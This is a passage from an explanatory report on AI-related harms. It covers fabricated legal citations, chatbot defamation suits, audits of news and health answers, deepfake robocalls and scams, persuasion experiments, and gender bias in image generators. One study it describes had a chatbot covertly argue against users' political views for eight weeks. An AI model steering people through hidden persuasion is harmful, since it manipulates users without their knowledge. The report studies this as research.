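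Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court cases involving false AI-generated material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It had listed 1,455 on 17 May, so he added about five a day, though some of those will be older rulings that he had only just found. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database relies partly on the public to send in cases. In June its 1,600 entries came from 35 countries, with Canada a distant second to the United States at 173.

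Charlotin requires stronger evidence than the general incident databases do. He generally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's allegation is not enough. A few cases are judgement calls, such as a 2023 Australian appeal in which the court called the citations fictitious but only suspected that a chatbot had supplied them. The true number of invented citations in court papers is certainly higher than his count, because some go unnoticed.

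Penalties have also grown. Voss reports that by June 2026 one US court had ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for citing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The fines don't cover all the harm. In a January 2026 ruling, the New York judge Linda Kevins pointed out that filings with fake citations waste the other side's money and the court's time, and can damage the reputation of judges named as authors of fake opinions. The opposing party may never have used a chatbot, but still has to pay a lawyer to search for cases that don't exist.

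### False accusations and defamation law

The opposing side in a court case can at least see an invented citation, but a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never see the accusation, and can't do anything about it unless they do.

In US law, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, and was at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

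Mark Walters lost his claim against OpenAI over the invented embezzlement accusation (Walters v. OpenAI, 2025). The Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the accusation, and that Walters could show neither negligence nor any loss. It also treated him as a public figure, and he had no evidence of actual malice. He could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

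The fault requirement in defamation law is hard to apply to chatbots. When a newspaper prints a false accusation, a claimant can ask what the reporter and editor knew, but nobody at OpenAI wrote or read the sentence about Walters before ChatGPT produced it. A company can no longer plead ignorance, however, if it lets its product repeat a particular falsehood after receiving a complaint about it.

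Two claims against Google are stronger on some of these points. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The company alleges that an overview falsely described it as a target of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts after searching for its name and seeing Google's results. If it can prove this, it will have readers who believed the statement and a financial loss, both of which Walters lacked.

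Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for at least $15 million. He alleges that its chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and that Google failed to fix this after he complained. Google replied that most of the claims concerned its older chatbot Bard and that anyone creative enough can prompt a chatbot into producing misleading statements. Starbuck is much better known than Wolf River, which is also suing Google, so he probably has to prove actual malice, and his complaints to Google could help him do so. He settled a similar claim against Meta in August 2025. Neither case against Google had reached trial by the end of 2025.

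The two claims could easily end differently. A ruling for Wolf River would mainly concern search summaries that people read without asking for them, while a ruling for Starbuck would do more to clarify what a developer must do once it knows of a false answer. A settlement in either case would not change the law as it stood after Walters.

### Audits of answers about news and civic life

Court cases are a poor guide to how often chatbots mislead people about public affairs, because few wrong answers about an election or an earthquake lead to a lawsuit. Three audits have measured this more directly, with quite different results.

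*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other organisations in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising (slanted wording that the source didn't contain) and context.

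Of the 2,709 answers to these common questions, 45% had at least one significant issue. (The often-quoted total of more than 3,000 includes extra questions on local topics.) Sourcing was the most frequent problem, at 31%, while 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem. The 45% therefore includes answers with no significant accuracy problem.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, which raised the overall average. The other three chatbots averaged about 34%, with Copilot at 37%, ChatGPT at 36% and Perplexity at 30%. Most of Gemini's issues involved sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact, attributed them to Radio France, and linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information.

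The type of question also made a big difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Kalai and colleagues would predict this low refusal rate, although a refusal is not always better than a partly flawed answer.

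In the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The 45% figure covers all 22 organisations, so it shouldn't be compared with the 51%. Both rounds tested models that the companies have since replaced.

The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they compete with chatbots for readers, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists are well placed to spot a misquotation of their own outlet, but they may judge it more severely than an ordinary reader would. Asking for a particular broadcaster's sources probably added to the sourcing problems, since it gave each chatbot another instruction that it could fail to follow.

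For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers compared the responses with prepared benchmark answers and assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

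Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. The recurring faults were subtler. Some chatbots presented outdated figures as current. Several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it, which could matter to someone deciding whether they qualify for a benefit. In a few cases the same chatbot gave materially different answers on different days, which a single round of questions, such as the EBU's, can't detect.

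In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Russia and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse.

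| Audit | What it tested | What counted against an answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Four free chatbots, 30 news questions, 14 languages | A significant issue on any of five journalistic criteria | 45% of 2,709 answers |
| Full Fact, 2026 | Leading chatbots, 22 questions a day for ten weeks | Falling short on facts, sources, timeliness, consistency or balance | Mixed: many reliable answers, recurring lapses |
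| Huo, 2026 | Six chatbots and four search engines, 30 questions | Repeating a known false story uncritically | Chatbots mostly debunked; AI search summaries did worse |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each audit counted as an error. An answer that correctly rejects a Russian propaganda story but links to the wrong article would pass NPR's test and could fail the EBU's. The choice of questions matters just as much. Older state propaganda has often been rebutted in print, and a chatbot with web search can find those rebuttals. A death toll that changes every few hours is harder to report correctly because articles that were right a day earlier are now wrong.

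The dates differ by more than a year, so some of the gap is probably real improvement, but it is hard to know how much because nobody has repeated the EBU's test with 2026 models. But in a test from the same month as NPR's, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several repeated the misinformation, some of it even after Full Fact had published its fact checks. Chatbots seem to have more trouble with new fakes than with established propaganda.

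NPR's result for search summaries deserves more attention than it usually gets. Unlike chatbot users, people who use a search engine get an AI summary without choosing to ask for one, and it appears above the links they could use to check it. An audit that covers only chatbots can therefore leave out the AI answers that many people see most often.

### Health answers in AI Overviews

Wrong summaries could do the most direct damage when they are about health. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation by the journalist Andrew Gregory, for which health charities and medical experts reviewed some of Google's AI Overviews. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told Gregory that the right advice was the opposite, because these patients often struggle to maintain their weight and may become too weak for treatment. Another gave normal ranges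 for liver blood tests with little allowance for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease might conclude that they were well. A third listed the smear test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer.

Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and were mostly accurate. It later removed overviews for some of the searches.

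Specialists identified and explained these errors, but the searches weren't a random sample, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Gregory also didn't identify a patient harmed by following the advice, so under the OECD's definitions the overviews are hazards. Such a patient would be very hard to find, because someone who skips a follow-up appointment after reading that their liver results are normal may get worse months later without connecting the two.

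The liver example resembles the mistake Full Fact found with rules in the four nations of the UK. The numbers may have been right for some people, but everybody got the same answer, without the conditions that decide whether it applies. Checking only whether each sentence is true can easily miss this.

### Are warnings enough?

Most chatbots come with a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. AI companies often rely on this notice, which is partly reasonable. No source is free of errors, a warning places no burden on the user, and many answers are easy to verify. For example, users can run a line of code or check a restaurant's address on a map.

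Warnings to check a chatbot's output should work best on lawyers, who have a professional duty to check citations, access to databases in which a search takes a minute or two, and opponents with every reason to catch their errors. The publicity around Mata v. Avianca also gave them a far more vivid warning than any notice under a chat window. Even so, Charlotin's database passed 2,000 cases. Many of these involve people who represent themselves rather than lawyers, and we don't know how many other users did check. But a warning clearly doesn't prevent the harm reliably, even where checking is easy and the penalty for not checking is severe.

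Ordinary users have less reason to check. In BBC research quoted in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. These are self-reported attitudes, so people may check more often than the figures suggest, but someone who completely trusts a summary is unlikely to open its sources.

People who try to check a chatbot's answers can also fail. Following the links is unreliable because almost a third of the answers in the EBU study had significant sourcing problems, including 72% of Gemini's. Asking the chatbot again is no better. The lawyers in Mata's case got fake opinions to support their fake citations. The chatbots Full Fact tested sometimes gave different answers from one day to the next, which reveals a problem but doesn't show which answer is right.

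A general warning also doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it applies equally to the boiling point of water and to the birthday of an obscure computer scientist. If they check everything, they lose most of the time the chatbot saved them. A model that answered the question about water and declined the one about the birthday would help them much more. The Google models in the benchmark come fairly close to this on hard factual questions, but they answer fewer of them.

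A warning to users does not protect other people from AI errors. Wolf River Electric could not check Google's summaries on behalf of its customers, and the notice in ChatGPT does not reach a judge whose name appears on an invented opinion. Errors can also damage trust in news organisations, since 42% of UK adults told the BBC they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

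The rulings in Walters v. OpenAI and Moffatt v. Air Canada differed on how far users must check what a chatbot tells them. Courts have gone beyond warnings in their own proceedings. According to the UNC Law Library, one US state has amended its court rules so that people who file documents must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The court can punish those people, but nobody has a comparable duty to check a search engine's summary of a blood test.

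## Synthetic images, audio and video used to deceive

Deepfakes are often made by people who intend to deceive, whereas when a chatbot invents a court case, usually nobody intended it to. The model that clones a voice for a deepfake works as designed, and the falsehood comes from whoever wrote the script and chose the audience. Making models more accurate would therefore do little to reduce this harm.

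People doctored photographs and imitated voices long before generative AI, but the technology makes fakes cheaper, faster to produce and more realistic. It also lets someone without special skills target a particular person. How much this matters depends on the goal. A fraudster needs one victim to believe the fake for an hour or so, while someone trying to swing an election usually has to influence thousands of voters.

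### The Biden robocall

On Saturday 20 January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI software. Seventy-six minutes later the magician sent back two recordings in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, for which he received $150. On Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls to voters in the state. The voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election". Kramer also had the calls display the phone number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US communications regulator, documents these events and fined Kramer $6 million.

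The FCC imposed the fine for the false caller ID, so it could also have fined someone who used a human impressionist instead of AI. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 criminal charges. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that Kramer's lawyers argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not approved. They also argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in that primary.

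Five months later, a federal judge in a civil case ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer had not appeared in court, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either the voters or the FCC.

The civil case provides little evidence of whether the fake worked. According to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), all three voters realised that the caller was not Biden, and all of them voted. Federal and state law set fixed damages, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly, so the voters did not have to prove that the call had misled them. The court accepted that the League of Women Voters, which also sued, had spent money correcting the message. But nobody has shown whether anyone stayed at home because of the call, or how many people did.

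### Elections in 2026

Before Kosovo's snap election on 7 June 2026, dozens of AI-generated images, altered videos and invented quotations targeted candidates from several parties, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo's Online Space Filled with AI-Generated Disinformation Ahead of Snap Elections* (2026). Atherton lists fake street interviews with voters and videos of a made-up conflict between Albin Kurti, leader of the party Vetëvendosje, and the former president Vjosa Osmani. The clips in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1521* (2026) appeared to show Kosovars abroad mobilising for Kurti. These clips could make his support look larger than it was, though they made no accusations against anyone.

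The election produced no decisive result. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, wrote that the opposition had not significantly increased its vote, and reported no major incidents apart from an assault on two candidates. KosovaPress' *PACE* reports that observers from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly found the voting orderly but were concerned about online disinformation. It was Kosovo's third parliamentary election in under 16 months, and the observers described voters as tired and disappointed. Any effect of the videos would be very hard to separate from the effects of this fatigue and disappointment, especially since the fakes targeted several parties.

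By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found more than 220 paid ads containing AI-generated material in the campaign for the November US midterm elections. Most did not tell viewers about the AI (Raw Story, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*, 2026). Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the ads, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). One realistic video showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11" (eNCA, *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms*, 2026). Others showed defaced Bibles and upscale dinners (Solender, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, 2026).

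Dale Leal (2026) pointed out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule governs the use of AI in political ads. The count of these ads includes any with AI-generated material, so some may not have misled anyone. No study of their effect on the vote seems to have appeared by early December.

### Scams with a familiar face or voice

The harm is easier to see in fraud because the victim loses a specific amount of money. Atherton lists an elderly person in Ontario who lost nearly $1 million in a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. A man in Somerset, England, lost £140,000 after a deepfake of the consumer journalist Martin Lewis promoted another cryptocurrency scam. In an earlier roundup, Atherton describes an Ohio man who authorised $20,000 in charges after watching a fake Elton John.

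Other fraudsters imitate their victims' relatives. Someone in Indore, India, lost about $2,000 to a caller who sounded like a family member, and a mother near San Francisco lost money in a fake kidnapping call that used her daughter's voice.

These cases come from press reports. Victims generally know how much money they lost but seldom know how the fraudster made a recording. Some might have lost the money without generative AI, since scams with fake celebrity endorsements predate it and can work with a photograph and an invented quotation. That is much less plausible for victims who heard a relative's cloned voice, because a criminal could hardly have hired an actor who sounded like the victim's daughter.

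Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, warned of videos in which its clinicians seemed to endorse weight-loss patches. Such scams can take victims' money, and Atherton notes that the fake endorsements may also change how people understand their health and what care they choose.

### Are fears of AI misinformation overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that generative AI would have at most modest effects on misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reached a similar conclusion from the elections of 2024. Their combined argument has three premises:

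1. Misinformation was already cheap and plentiful, so a larger supply does not meet any unmet demand.
2. People have limited attention and mostly give it to mainstream sources, so few of them will see the extra material.
3. Those who do see it rarely change their minds, because persuasion is difficult and the keenest consumers of misinformation already agree with it.

For the first premise, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, and every estimate was a few hundred dollars or less. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, were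 seven times as common as AI-generated content in the 2024 US election.

This is good evidence about the fakes that people caught. A database of known cases cannot include a deepfake that fooled everyone, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that theirs may have many gaps. Estimating the cost of each fake separately also misses the main saving, which comes when someone needs a thousand different ones. That matters most for fraud, which Kapoor and Narayanan set aside as a different problem because a more sophisticated video could well make a scam more convincing. The first premise therefore provides little evidence about scams that use AI to imitate a relative.

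The second premise depends on the cost of distribution, which AI doesn't reduce much. Simon and colleagues add that misleading content is rare compared with reliable content. To tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.

The midterm ads partly support this. If the $137 million and the 220 ads refer to the same material, the average is roughly $600,000 per ad, and most of that presumably paid for airtime. However, the premise doesn't account for paid advertising. Misinformation that people have to look for mostly reaches committed partisans, but a campaign can pay to reach people who weren't looking for it. Simon and colleagues also say that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

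Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted outsized effects of generative AI had not happened, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Two experiments published in 2026 are relevant to the third premise. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

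The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted a conversation's effect very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. People's sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were wrong.

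Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had agreed to a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's earlier view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

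Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure, the average of three questions on a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 points for covert argument and 0.49 for the open conversation.

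Much of the difference comes from exposure. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

Lower exposure only partly explains why the covert conversations had a smaller effect than the open one. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the covert group's 0.05 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.1 for those who received the argument because of their group, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation naming basic income, against 212 in the open chat.

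The comparison of 21 points with 1 probably exaggerates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the open conversation, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments most of the initial effect disappeared within months. The covert messages came at various times over eight weeks, so some of their effect may have faded before the final survey. The covert effect was nearly three times as large among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the survey, which is consistent with fading, although that comparison was not randomised.

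Together, the experiments undermine the third premise as a general claim. People who sit through a long argument do change their minds, though most of the change doesn't last. The main reason not to be alarmed is that people seldom have such conversations in ordinary use. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterms approaching, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. That share could grow, and they note that even a small shift could matter in a close election.

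Persuasion is also different from deception, and neither experiment showed anyone a deepfake. A chatbot can persuade people with true statements, and a fake can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. Kramer's call, for example, would have done harm if Biden's supporters had stayed at home, even if they liked him as much as before. The covert chatbot falls in between, because its purpose was hidden even when its arguments were sound. The experiments are therefore a good guide to the risk from biased chatbots but a poor one to the risk from forged recordings.

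### Real footage dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan count this among the real dangers of AI. Simon and colleagues are less worried, arguing that such denials depend more on partisanship and trust than on technology. They note that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before current AI tools existed.

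Chatbots have since caused a version of this harm without anyone intending to deceive. In March 2026, amid rumours during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu appeared in a video to prove he was alive. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reportedly classified the genuine video as a deepfake, according to Atherton. The same month, Grok and Google's Gemini reportedly misidentified an authentic photograph of a graveyard, taken after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a picture of an unrelated disaster.

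Two entries based on press reports don't show how often chatbots make this mistake or how many people believed them. The mistake is unsurprising, though, because many models guess when they don't know the answer to a factual question, and it is often very hard to tell whether a video is real. A watermark could identify some generated files, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a recording is genuine.

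Netanyahu could answer the rumour by appearing in public again. Replying was harder for the people who took or shared the photograph from Minab, who would have needed someone to compare it with other images of the place.

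## Bias amplification and how it is measured

If an image model draws a man nearly every time someone asks for "a photo of an engineer", its output is skewed. Bias amplification is a more specific charge, that the output is more skewed than some stated baseline. To measure it, researchers generate many images from the same prompt, count how often a group appears, and subtract that group's share in the baseline:

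$$\text{gap} = \text{share in output} - \text{share in baseline}$$

If women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 20% of the pictures, the gap is −10 percentage points. A negative gap for women means the pictures exaggerate the imbalance in occupations where men hold most of the jobs, and shrink or reverse it in those where women do.

The original measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that label photographs rather than generate them. In one training set, women were 67% of the people shown cooking. When the trained model labelled new photographs, it marked 84% of the cooks as women. To average over many activities, Zhao and colleagues took each activity *o* together with the gender *g* that was already in the majority for it:

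$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/2}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

Here *b\** is the gender's share in the training data, *b̃* is its share in the model's labels, and |*O*| is the number of activities. The average came to 5 points. (Harm amplification is a different idea. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, use it for an image that is more violent or sexual than its prompt, whoever it shows.)

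### Three baselines

Zhao and colleagues compared the model with its training data. Other audits use the real population, usually government workforce figures, or simply an equal split. The choice can change the verdict completely. Suppose a model draws 100 brewers, 20 of them women, and 100 tailors, 80 of them women. All the figures here are invented:

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Gap | Verdict |
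|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% of brewers, 80% of tailors | 0 and 0 | Faithful |
| Workforce | 30% of brewers, 70% of tailors | −10 and +10 | Amplified |
| Equal split, all 200 pictures together | 50% | 0 | Balanced |

The last conclusion depends on combining the two jobs. Each job alone is 30 points from an equal split, so an audit that reports only an overall total can miss a strong stereotype.

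The three baselines measure different things. Comparing a model's output with its training data shows whether the model added any skew. Comparing the output with workforce figures shows whether it misrepresents who does a job, whatever the cause. Comparing it with an equal split requires no data about the world, but any imbalance then counts as a fault, even one that exists in real life. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn that researchers often say "amplification" when they have compared a model only with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or copied it.

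### How the skew gets into the pictures

Most of the models in these audits are diffusion models. The software turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and starts from an image of random noise. The model then removes the noise in steps, using the embedding as a guide, until a picture remains. Skew can enter before, during and after training.

Developers collect most of the training images and captions from the web, including whatever imbalances they contain. Cleaning the data can make those imbalances worse. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) note in *Stable Bias* that OpenAI's attempt to filter explicit images out of the training data for its image model DALL-E 2 contributed to bias amplification. Bias can also appear in the text embedding, which is computed from the prompt before the model generates an image. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023)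 compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions of them in three releases of Stable Diffusion, a family of image models that anyone can download, and traced the gender bias back to the embedding.

Captions cause a subtler problem, because people tend to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined captions in LAION, the public collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. The captions gave the person's sex for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Pictures captioned simply "mechanic", the word a user is likely to type, therefore show a higher proportion of men than pictures of mechanics in general.

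Settings that somebody chooses after training also have an effect. At each step a diffusion model typically makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and a guidance setting *w* exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{guided} = \text{with prompt} + w\,(\text{with prompt} - \text{without prompt})$$

A higher guidance weight *w* makes the picture fit the prompt more closely, but it also pulls the picture towards the most typical example. Roos and colleagues trained models on data with a known bias, such as faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same trained model produced output that was less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few steps, and more skewed than the data with strong guidance. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of lawyers drawn as men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% when only the number of steps changed. The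 score for image quality levelled off early, while the skew kept growing.

Many developers also tune their models on human preferences. People pick the image they prefer from a pair or small set, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the image model to score well on the reward model. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced each stage of this process for video. Two widely used sets of human choices favoured white people, the reward models trained on them amplified the preference, and video models tuned with those reward models inherited it.

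Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a similar bias in still images. They took pictures of people of various races, used prompts that didn't mention race, and adjusted the starting noise to raise a reward model's score. Using one reward model turned 89% of the non-white people white, and using another turned 76% white. The second also turned more than 39% of the women into men. This method optimizes for the score much more strongly than ordinary use would, so the percentages are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its usual strength.

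Gender bias in generated images can also skew towards feminine faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces. Participants ranked the faces they found attractive higher, even when comparing two real photographs and even when the instructions mentioned only image quality. Four of the five preference-based reward models also favoured attractive faces, and generating images to score well on such models shifted the faces towards younger and more feminine ones.

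### The first audits

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations and compared them with US labour statistics. They classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56% of real ones, and all of the generated nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women. They sorted the faces with CLIP, which Stable Diffusion also used to represent prompts, so any bias in CLIP could have affected both the pictures and the labels. Ten occupations is also a small sample, and several were already known for their imbalance.

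Luccioni and colleagues covered 146 occupations and three systems. To avoid assigning a gender to each face themselves, they had a captioning model describe every picture and then counted words such as "man" and "woman". Of the captions with a gendered word, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women made up 47% of the real workforce in these occupations. A second model, asked about each person's appearance, gave similar results.

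The two audits reached different conclusions about OpenAI's image generator. Bianchi and colleagues looked at the first page of DALL-E's results for various prompts and thought its safeguards had made the pictures of occupations fairly diverse. Luccioni and colleagues counted systematically and found that DALL-E 2's images were the most male of the three systems', but OpenAI may have changed the product between the two audits.

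### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

These early results concern models that their developers have long since replaced. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether newer versions are less biased by comparing four generations of Stable Diffusion. They chose 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, and wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each, such as "a headshot of a judge". Each version generated 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000. The software DeepFace labelled every image as a man or a woman, and Gupta and Brown compared the results with US workforce figures for 2023.

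| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, share of all images | 77.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% | 70.1% |
| Gap for women, all 20 occupations (points) | −27.1 | −27.6 | −31.2 | −20.4 |
| Gap for women, ten historically female occupations (points) | −41.1 | −39.8 | −45.9 | −26.0 |
| Average distance from an equal split (points) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |

Overall, 76.4% of the images showed men. Women made up 48% of real scientists but 1% to 18% of those pictured, depending on the model version. SDXL, one of the most widely used versions, was the most skewed.

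The paper's summary gives the average shortfall of women as 20 to 46 points, but that range combines two rows of the table. The averages for all 20 occupations range from 20 to 31 points. The 46 is the largest average for the historically female occupations alone.

Most of the shortfall comes from jobs that women dominate. Women are 74% of teachers in the workforce figures but were 17% of the teachers drawn by SD 2.1. They are 92% of hair stylists but were 31% of those drawn by SDXL. These pictures reverse the stereotype that such jobs are women's work, so "amplification", the paper's term for the gap, describes them poorly. A general tendency to draw men would explain them better. In the historically male jobs the gap is only 13 to 17 points, but women hold only about 20% of those jobs, so the pictures showed almost no women.

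The newest version, SD 3 Medium, improved on the oldest, SD 1.5, when measured against the workforce, where it has the smallest gap. Measured against an equal split, the two are level. SD 3 Medium generated more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier versions. The share of white faces rose slightly, from 57% in SD 1.5 to 62%.

The study has several weaknesses:

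- One of the researchers checked DeepFace's labels on just 50 images and agreed with 48. A sample that small is compatible with an error rate of about one in seven. Even if every error had turned a woman into a man, women would still make up less than 40% of the images.
- "Scientist" covers fields from physics, about 20% female, to psychology, about 75%. If the word suggests a physicist, the gap shrinks from at least 30 points to somewhere between 2 and 19. "Cleaner" has a similar problem, because it combines janitors with housekeepers.
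- All four versions ran at the same low resolution and the same guidance setting. SDXL and SD 3 Medium are designed for larger images, and guidance can change the skew, so part of the difference between versions may come from the set-up.
- The newest version tested dates from 2024, and Gupta and Brown's hardware could not run its successors.

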